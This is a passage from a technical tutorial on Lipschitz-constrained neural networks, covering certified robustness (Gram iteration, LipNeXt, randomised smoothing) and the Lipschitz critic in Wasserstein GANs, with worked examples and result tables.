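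Someone could exploit such a flaw to publish a model with a false claim of robustness. The published GloRo results are not necessarily badly wrong, because those networks were not designed to exploit it. When Tobler and colleagues trained GloRo networks themselves, the reference implementation gave a CRA at most 0.22 percentage points higher than their own verified certifier did.

Even a program without bugs can overstate the certified radius, because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below and can make L too small. In the earlier example of diag(2, 1), stopping after one round would inflate the radius by about 2%. If the starting vector lay exactly along the second axis, the estimate would stay at 1 and the radius would be double the correct value. Leino and colleagues run the method after training until the estimate stops changing, which makes large errors unlikely but doesn't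 rule them out. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction term that gives a valid upper bound at least about 20% of the time from one random start. Taking the largest result from 128 starts lowers the probability of failure to less than one in a trillion.

### Bounding the spectral norm from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, offer a method that needs no such probability. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest of them. Gram iteration makes this upper bound tight:

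1. Replace W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value.
2. Repeat this t times, so that the largest singular value dominates the rest.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result and take its 2ᵗ-th root, which undoes the squaring.

For diag(2, 1), the Frobenius norm is √5, or about 2.236. One step gives diag(4, 1), whose Frobenius norm is √17, and the square root of that is about 2.031. A second step gives about 2.001. Every value is above 2, so it is safe to stop at any point. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration matched the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation, however, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. For convolutional layers, the method relies on the Fourier transform, which assumes the image wraps around at its edges,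 but most networks pad the edges with zeros.

Tobler and colleagues built their certifier on Gram iteration and wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The specification covers the whole computation from weights to certificate. If the program certifies a vector of scores at radius ε, then for every input that produces those scores, no input within distance ε gets a different class. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. It shortens intermediate results to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, but adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

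The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the constant vectors b. On such an MNIST network, the certifier computed the bounds in 17 minutes and gave a CRA of 95.40% at radius 0.3, 0.01 points below the unverified figure. On CIFAR-10, it took 19 hours and gave 35.95% at radius 0.141. This low CRA comes from the network rather than the verification, since the unverified figure was only 0.22 points higher. The network's accuracy was just 57.7% because fully connected layers are poorly suited to photographs. Once the bounds are computed, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

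### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. Rounding makes the network's output change in small jumps, so the function has no Lipschitz constant, and a certificate that is valid for the real-number network may be false for the network that runs.

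*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a certificate false. Certificates are usually conservative, but not by enough to prevent this, and the paper gives counterexamples even to a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly. An adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

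The remedy in Murray's paper keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how much the floating-point scores can differ from the real ones anywhere in the ball. The method also checks conditions that exclude overflow, where a number becomes too large to represent. In a simplified version, suppose rounding moves each score by at most η. It can then change one class's lead over another by up to 2η at the original input and by up to another 2η at the perturbed one. A computed margin above √2 · L · ε + 4η is enough to guarantee the same class throughout the ball.

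## LipNeXt: a billion-parameter classifier with Lipschitz constant one

GloRo training tightens the product bound but leaves a gap between the bound and the true constant. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because its design keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below one, however it is trained. With L = 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters.

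### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, since ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². All its singular values are therefore one. The product bound is loose when one matrix stretches a direction that the next one shrinks, and orthogonal matrices do neither. Their product is also orthogonal, so the true Lipschitz constant and the product bound are both one.

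Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm also caps the constant at one, but it does not make the bound tight. It turns the earlier pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) into diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The bound for the new pair is one, but their product shrinks every vector by a factor of 100. The margins and certified radii shrink by the same factor.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep weights orthogonal. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies, which modify the loss, the network or the optimiser.

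Parseval networks add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, using the Frobenius norm. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeated steps change a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Running these steps to convergence after every weight update takes too long, so in practice the method takes only a few, while the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality. The weights end up close to orthogonal, with no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant.

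A parameterisation lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal W by a fixed formula. With A = θ − θᵀ, three such formulas are:

- the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- the exponential, W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
- BRO (block reflector orthogonal), W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows

The first two work because A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The transpose of exp(A) is therefore exp(−A), which is also its inverse. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation. BRO reverses every direction that the columns of θ span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, so it cannot produce any matrix of the BRO form.

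These formulas give exact orthogonality, but training has to compute them in every forward pass and backpropagate through them. Convolutions add more computation, because the Cayley and BRO versions need Fourier transforms in every layer, and SOC, the convolutional version of the exponential, sums a truncated series for each input even after training.

LipNeXt leaves the task to the optimiser. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. Training starts on this surface and moves along it. In its simplest form, one update works as follows:

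1. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Keep the part of it that points along the surface, which is given by the skew-symmetric matrix S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).
3. Replace W with W · exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is too. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be slow, but large networks need learning rates of around 0.001, which make the exponent small. Hu and colleagues therefore truncate its power series at the second power if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, at the third if it is below 0.25 and at the fourth if it is below 1. Otherwise, they compute the full exponential.

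The truncation leaves a small error that accumulates. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, stopping at the first power lengthens every vector by 0.045% per step, or by a factor of about 90 over 10,000 steps. Including the second power reduces the total growth to 0.1%. To remove the remaining error, Hu and colleagues compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and replace W with UVᵀ, which resets every singular value to one. Without this correction, CRA on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. It is doubtful that even the 72.3% is truly certified, because the certificate depends on the weights being orthogonal.

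### Activations that preserve length

ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. An ordinary network can make up for this loss with larger weights, but orthogonal weights cannot be scaled up. If every ReLU layer removed half of the gradient's squared length, 32 layers would shorten the gradient by a factor of 65,536.

A ReLU network can, for example, compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each weight vector has norm √2. Scaling both to norm one reduces the output to |x|/2, even though |x| is already 1-Lipschitz.

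GroupSort activations avoid the loss by sorting the neurons' values within small groups. Sorting rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. MinMax, the activation in GloRo Nets, is GroupSort with groups of two. With the weights (1, −1)/√2 in both layers, a MinMax network outputs exactly |x|.

LipNeXt uses β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1. With β = ½, β-Abs can reproduce MinMax when combined with rotations. Rotating the pair (3, 5) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 8)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first number gives (2, 8)/√2, and rotating back gives (5, 3), which is the sorted pair. Hu and colleagues use β = 0.75, which raised CRA on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 72.7% with MinMax to 73.2%.

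ReLU can also work inside a residual block. For example, x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. More generally, a block x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz if τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks of such blocks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. They know of no equivalent result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

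### The LipNeXt block

Inside LipNeXt, an image is a grid of positions, each with a vector of C channels. A block transforms this grid in six steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all of its channels, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply each position's vector by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one position to the left, one sixteenth to the right, one sixteenth up and one sixteenth down. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other.
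4. Multiply by Rᵀ.
5. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M and add a vector b.
6. Apply β-Abs.

The additions in steps 1 and 5 cancel when one compares two inputs, the shift only rearranges numbers, and the other steps are 1-Lipschitz, so the whole block is 1-Lipschitz. R determines which combinations of channels the shift moves, and without the shift, Rᵀ would undo R. After the last block, a pooling layer takes the square root of the sum of squares over all positions for each channel, which is also 1-Lipschitz. A plain average over 64 positions would have a Lipschitz constant of only 1/8 and waste most of the margin.

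The shift replaces the convolutions that usually combine information from neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues justify it with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel, the small grid of weights it slides over the image, has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

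Their proof has a gap. They show that the squares of the entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1, and infer that only one entry can be non-zero. But the entries ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ meet both conditions, and they preserve length on a grid three positions wide. The theorem holds if the grid is at least 2k − 1 positions wide and high for a k × k kernel. Preserving length requires the kernel to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. In one dimension, a kernel with two or more non-zero entries fails this requirement, because one can shift the copy until only the first and last of those entries overlap, and their product isn't zero.

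On CIFAR-10, the network without any shift had a CRA of 53.6%, compared with 73.2% for the standard version. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

### Why there is no attention

Attention replaces each token, such as an image patch or a piece of a word, with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which a softmax turns into positive numbers that sum to one. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this form of attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

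In the simplest case, each token is a single number, and the weight of xⱼ in the average for xᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is 0, all N weights are equal, and the derivative of the ith output with respect to xᵢ is 1/N plus the variance of the tokens. This derivative is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax itself has constant ½ in every ℓp norm, so the dot products cause these large derivatives.

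*How Smooth Is Attention?* shows that, even on a bounded region, attention's Lipschitz constant can grow with the square root of the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, which gives a global bound, but that bound also grows with the number of tokens. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports that CertViT, a vision transformer with this type of attention, has a CRA of 33.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper's own network, also called LipShiFT, replaces attention with shifts, much as LipNeXt does, and reaches 63.2% and 28.1%. LipShiFT's figures need some caution, because Menon and colleagues reduce the computed bound by the dropout rate without proving that the result is still a bound.

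Language models lose much of their accuracy when trained to have a small Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10. It predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant of the network with this bound may be far smaller. Its largest activation on one batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, though a sample of activations can't prove a smaller bound.

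Theoretical work in 2026 has removed the dependence on the number of tokens. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, write each attention layer as a small step downhill on a convex function. The output is then 1-Lipschitz in the token being updated if the other tokens stay fixed. The permitted step size depends on the range of values that reach each layer, and Furuya and colleagues name the difficulty of determining this range as an obstacle to certifying real networks. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives a bound, also independent of the number of tokens, for a gated form of attention.

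Dhar et al. (2026) combined convolutions with randomised attention in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, raising certified accuracy on chest X-rays by up to about 7.3%. However, Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

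Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with EMMA, a relative of the GloRo loss that demands a margin from each rival class and adjusts the training radius as it goes. They compared it with earlier networks built for certification. AOL uses nearly orthogonal layers, LiResNet penalises spectral norms that it estimates by power iteration, and BRONet uses the BRO formula. The CIFAR-10 results without extra training data are:

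| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

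LipNeXt has a slightly higher CRA than a BRONet of about the same size at the smallest radius, and its lead grows to about three points at the largest. The larger LipNeXt has a lower CRA than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. When they added images generated by a diffusion model, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% accuracy and a CRA of 81.7% at 36/255, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for BRONet with the same kind of data. More data generally helps this type of network. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

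On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, trained for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
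| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

No single network achieves both 57.0% accuracy and a CRA of 22.4% at radius 1. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet without generated images but only half a point ahead of BRONet with them, and it has more than 20 times as many parameters. The eight-point gain at radius 1 is over a network about 40 times smaller, so it doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size.

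LipNeXt's design makes billion-parameter models practical to train. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run stably in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic.

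To study scaling, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes. The parameter counts below follow from two width × width matrices per block:

| Blocks | Width | Parameters | Accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 67 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 268 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 67 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
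| 128 | 2,048 | 1.07 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 8,192 | 1.07 billion | 49.5% | 28.6% |

Each doubling of the width added three to four points of CRA with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 blocks added only 0.6 points. LipNeXt is the most recent image-classification architecture in Brau and colleagues' tutorial.

### Why smooth networks may need to be large

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason to expect gains from size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose there are n training examples, each input has d dimensions, and the labels contain some random noise. If a function with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

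√(nd / p).

A network can fit n labels with about n parameters, but it needs about nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n and the input dimension d grow.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data distribution. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional unit sphere have this property, since most values of an L-Lipschitz function there lie within about L/√d of the average. Fitting the noise requires larger deviations at many of the n points. A single function chosen in advance has a probability of roughly exp(−nd/L²) of deviating this much, ignoring constants. A family with p parameters of limited size contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

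The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues, which is robust at every training point, is about this size because it stores n images of d numbers each.

The product nd is about 154 million for CIFAR-10 and about 190 billion for ImageNet at a typical resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet figure is nearly 100 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. The actual requirement is probably lower, because neighbouring pixels are similar and images vary in far fewer than d independent ways. The theorem also concerns only the fit to training data. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has more than nd for CIFAR-10 but still overfits. The scaling results on ImageNet are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it, since ordinary networks also improve with size.

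### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomised smoothing. The two approaches give the best certified results in Euclidean distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most frequent class. It works with any classifier, including a transformer with attention.

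The certificate is again a Lipschitz bound, as Brau and colleagues explain. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier returns a given class for x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and φ its density, the bell curve. The transformed score s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, for the following reasons:

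1. In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope of p is 1/σ times the average of u · z over the noise, counting only noise for which the classifier returns the class and zero elsewhere.
2. For a given value of p, this average is largest if the classifier returns the class exactly when u · z exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be −s for the probability to equal p, and the average is then φ(s). The slope of p is therefore at most φ(s)/σ.
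3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(s). Multiplying the two gives a slope of at most 1/σ for s.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes. Their transformed scores can approach each other at a rate of at most 2/σ, so the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. With only two classes, a radius of 1 requires a p_A of about 0.977 for σ = 0.5, or 0.841 for σ = 1. More noise thus lowers the p_A needed to certify a given radius, but it also makes images harder to classify.

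At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing correctly certifies a much larger share of test images than LipNeXt, which reaches 22.4%. The original version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified about 37%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 54.3% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before passing each image to a strong pretrained classifier. The comparison isn't quite even, because the pretrained classifier was trained on additional images.

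Smoothing takes much more computation than LipNeXt, which needs one forward pass per image. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands, which has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius is about 3.8σ.

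A smoothing certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability of at most 0.1% per image. Hu and colleagues consider even this unacceptable for security-critical uses. Their objection seems overstated, because if all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number reduces the probability of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. A LipNeXt certificate involves no sampling, but Brau and colleagues point out that its validity depends on the low-precision arithmetic used to keep the weights orthogonal.

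### The gap to adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs images to fool the network during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. The attack only approximates the worst perturbation, so the method does not certify robustness, and a stronger attack may lower the measured accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 result that Brau and colleagues cite is 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images.

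This is lower than LipNeXt's certified 81.7%, but the attack was much stronger. It could change every colour value by up to 8/255, for a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, because changing a single colour value by 36/255 exceeds the attack's limit. Still, LipNeXt's CRA falls to 55.8% at a radius of only 108/255, or about 0.42.

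## The Wasserstein GAN: why its critic must be Lipschitz

A certified classifier needs a Lipschitz bound to calculate its radius, but the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) needs one during training because its loss otherwise has no finite maximum. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) introduced the method to fix a failure of the original GAN loss, under which a good discriminator leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from.

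### A discriminator that is too good

The discriminator D pushes the original GAN loss, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], up and the generator G pushes it down. If the real and generated samples have densities p_r and p_g, the best discriminator against a fixed generator is

D*(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x)).

With this discriminator, the loss equals 2 · JS − 2 log 2. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

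JS = ½ E_r[log(p_r / m)] + ½ E_g[log(p_g / m)],

where m is the average of the two densities, and E_r and E_g are averages over real and generated samples. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.693, if they do not overlap.

Without overlap, D* is 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. If there is a gap between the two sets, D* can be constant in a small neighbourhood of each sample, so its gradient with respect to the image is zero there. This gradient is a factor in the generator's update, so the update is zero too.

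*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) argues that this is the normal case. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 3,072 values can only produce images in a set of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the space of all images. Real images probably also lie close to a low-dimensional set. Two such sets almost never coincide over a whole region, so a perfect discriminator exists even if they cross. The paper proves that if D is within ε of this discriminator, in both value and slope, the norm of the generator's gradient is less than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters.

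They also trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

Ian Goodfellow's team, which introduced GANs in 2014, had already recommended a workaround where the generator minimises −log D(G(z)) instead. If D is the sigmoid of a raw score a, the slope with respect to a is −D for the original generator loss and −(1 − D) for the alternative. For a generated image with D = 0.001, the original loss passes on only 0.1% of the score's gradient, while the alternative, called the non-saturating loss, passes on 99.9%. Arjovsky and Bottou found that with the non-saturating loss, the generator's gradients became larger and noisier the longer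 they trained the discriminator, and updates with these gradients made the samples worse.

### Two parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a generator that has a single parameter θ. The real data are spread evenly along the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The generator outputs (θ, z), with z spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its samples form a parallel segment |θ| away.

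When θ is not zero, the segments do not overlap. At each real point, the average density m is half the real density, so the logarithm in the first term is log 2. The same holds for the generated points in the second term, so JS = log 2. JS stays at log 2 as θ approaches zero and drops to zero only when the segments coincide. Its slope is therefore zero at every θ where the generator still needs training.

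The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one has to move the probability mass of one distribution to turn it into the other:

W = min E‖x − y‖,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing real samples x with generated samples y. In the example, every point has to move sideways by at least |θ|, and moving each one straight across is enough, so W = |θ|. This has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution, so gradient descent moves the generator towards the data from any distance.

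### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

Finding the best pairing between two distributions of images is intractable. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality replaces this minimum with a maximum over functions f that assign a score to each sample:

W = max (E_r[f(x)] − E_g[f(y)]), over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

A WGAN trains a neural network, the critic, to serve as f. The easier half of the theorem is that no 1-Lipschitz critic can make the difference between the two averages exceed W. For any pairing, that difference is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs, which is at most the average of ‖x − y‖. The harder half is that the best critic reaches W. For the parallel lines with positive θ, the critic that returns minus the horizontal coordinate does so. It scores every real point 0 and every generated point −θ, so the difference is θ.

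Without the Lipschitz condition, the maximum is infinite whenever the distributions differ. If a critic's averages on the two distributions differ by 0.01, multiplying its output by 1,000 raises the difference to 10, and larger multipliers raise it without limit. If the condition allows a Lipschitz constant of K instead of 1, the maximum is K · W, and the generator's gradient keeps its direction. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the value of K, as a robustness certificate does, as long as K is finite and stays the same.

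An upper limit on the critic's slope prevents gradients from vanishing only in combination with the critic's loss. A flat critic also satisfies the limit, but minimising the loss pushes the critic to be as steep as the limit allows. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) prove this for the optimal critic in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. Between a generated sample and its real partner in the best pairing, this critic rises by exactly the distance between them. A 1-Lipschitz function can only do so by rising with slope one along the whole line between them. Wherever the critic is differentiable on that line, its gradient therefore has length one and points straight at the real partner.

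Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that one can and should train the critic to optimality before each generator update, which would be harmful in the original GAN. In practice, they update the critic five times per generator update. They assume the critic is optimal at every step, so their argument does not apply when both networks learn at the same time. In that case, the networks can circle the equilibrium even if the critic is Lipschitz.

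### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues keep the critic Lipschitz by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. The critic's Lipschitz constant is then at most some finite K, which depends on the clipping threshold and the architecture. They call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" and invite others to improve on it. They expect a large threshold to slow the critic's training and a small one to make gradients vanish in deep networks.

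The threshold is hard to choose because its effect compounds with depth. A 512 × 512 matrix whose entries are randomly c or −c has a spectral norm of about 2c√512, which is 0.45 for c = 0.01 and 4.5 for c = 0.1. Over twelve such layers, the product bound is about 0.00007 for c = 0.01 and more than 70 million for c = 0.1. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a 12-layer critic on a two-dimensional spiral with thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found that the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer.

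They also found that clipping makes critics too simple. They trained critics on several toy data sets, using real data plus Gaussian noise in place of a generator's output. Most weights ended up at either end of the permitted range, and the critics captured only the rough shape of the data. Training a critic to have the steepest possible slope under a limit on individual weights tends to push all the weights to that limit, which leaves little freedom to represent anything complicated.

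### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, and their method became known as WGAN-GP. For each example, the critic's loss works as follows:

1. Take a real sample x and a generated sample x̃, paired at random.
2. Choose a random point x̂ on the straight line between them.
3. Compute D(x̃) − D(x) + λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)², with λ = 10.

The penalty targets a gradient norm of exactly one, rather than at most one, because the optimal critic has this norm on the lines between real and generated samples paired by optimal transport. Gulrajani and colleagues also tried a penalty that applies only to norms above one. Across 174 architectures, the exact target did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

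The theorem about the optimal critic covers only the lines between points matched by the best pairing, but the algorithm pairs samples at random. Suppose the real points are 0 and 10 and the generated points are 1 and 9. The best pairing joins 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, and an optimal critic can be flat between 1 and 9. A random pairing may join 0 with 9, and the penalty then pushes the critic toward a slope of one between 1 and 9 as well.

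The gradient penalty acts only at sampled points, so it does not enforce a global Lipschitz bound. Gulrajani and colleagues call enforcing the constraint everywhere intractable. The critic can be steeper away from the sampled points, just as CLEVER can miss a steep region because it samples gradients. Spectral normalisation constrains the weight matrices, so it applies to the whole input space.

Even at the sampled points, the critic's gradient norm can exceed one if the gain in score outweighs the penalty. In the parallel-lines example, a critic with slope s gains sθ and incurs a penalty of 10(s − 1)², so its best slope is 1 + θ/20. At θ = 1 the slope is 1.05, but at θ = 20 it is 2, and the critic's estimate of the distance is 40 instead of 20. The constant K therefore changes as the generator improves, so the loss is not a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance.

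The method also restricts the critic's architecture. The penalty applies to each image separately, but batch normalisation makes each image's score depend on the rest of the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore omit batch normalisation from the critic and recommend layer normalisation, which doesn't create this dependence.

### Two hundred random architectures

To test whether WGAN-GP trains more reliably, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 architectures at random. The generator and the discriminator each had 4, 8, 12 or 20 layers, one of four activation functions and one of three widths, with or without normalisation. They trained each architecture on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, once as a standard GAN and once as a WGAN-GP, and counted a run as successful if its Inception score exceeded a threshold. This score is high if an image classifier confidently assigns each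 image to a class and the images cover many classes. For comparison, an ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24.

| Inception score above | Standard GAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 200 |
| 3 | 111 | 198 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 |
| 8 | 1 | 34 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

At each of the 17 thresholds that Gulrajani and colleagues tried, at most two architectures succeeded only as a standard GAN. In a second test, on photographs of bedrooms, WGAN-GP was the only one of four methods that trained every architecture, including networks with 101 layers, with a single set of hyperparameters.

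This is strong evidence that WGAN-GP is less sensitive to architecture. Gulrajani and colleagues caution that they chose the set to show a regime where their method succeeds, not to represent all useful architectures. With an equivalent architecture, WGAN-GP's image quality was only comparable to a standard GAN's. We also can't tell from the comparison which part of the method helps, because the two methods differed in their loss, penalty, optimiser settings and, for some architectures, type of normalisation. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the penalty requires testing a standard GAN with a gradient penalty.

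### The penalty without the Wasserstein loss

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) trained such GANs. They first ran the parallel-lines example as an experiment, using the non-saturating loss and no penalty. The generator learned to match the data, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives it no useful gradient. They conclude that the divergence describes the equilibrium of GAN training but not the path to it. The vanishing-gradient argument applies to the original generator loss, which practitioners rarely used.

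The plain non-saturating GAN was less reliable than this one success suggests. It fit the data less well in higher dimensions and was the most sensitive of the tested methods to hyperparameters. It also did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10, which is consistent with Arjovsky and Bottou's warning about overtrained discriminators. Adding the penalty from WGAN-GP reduced these problems.

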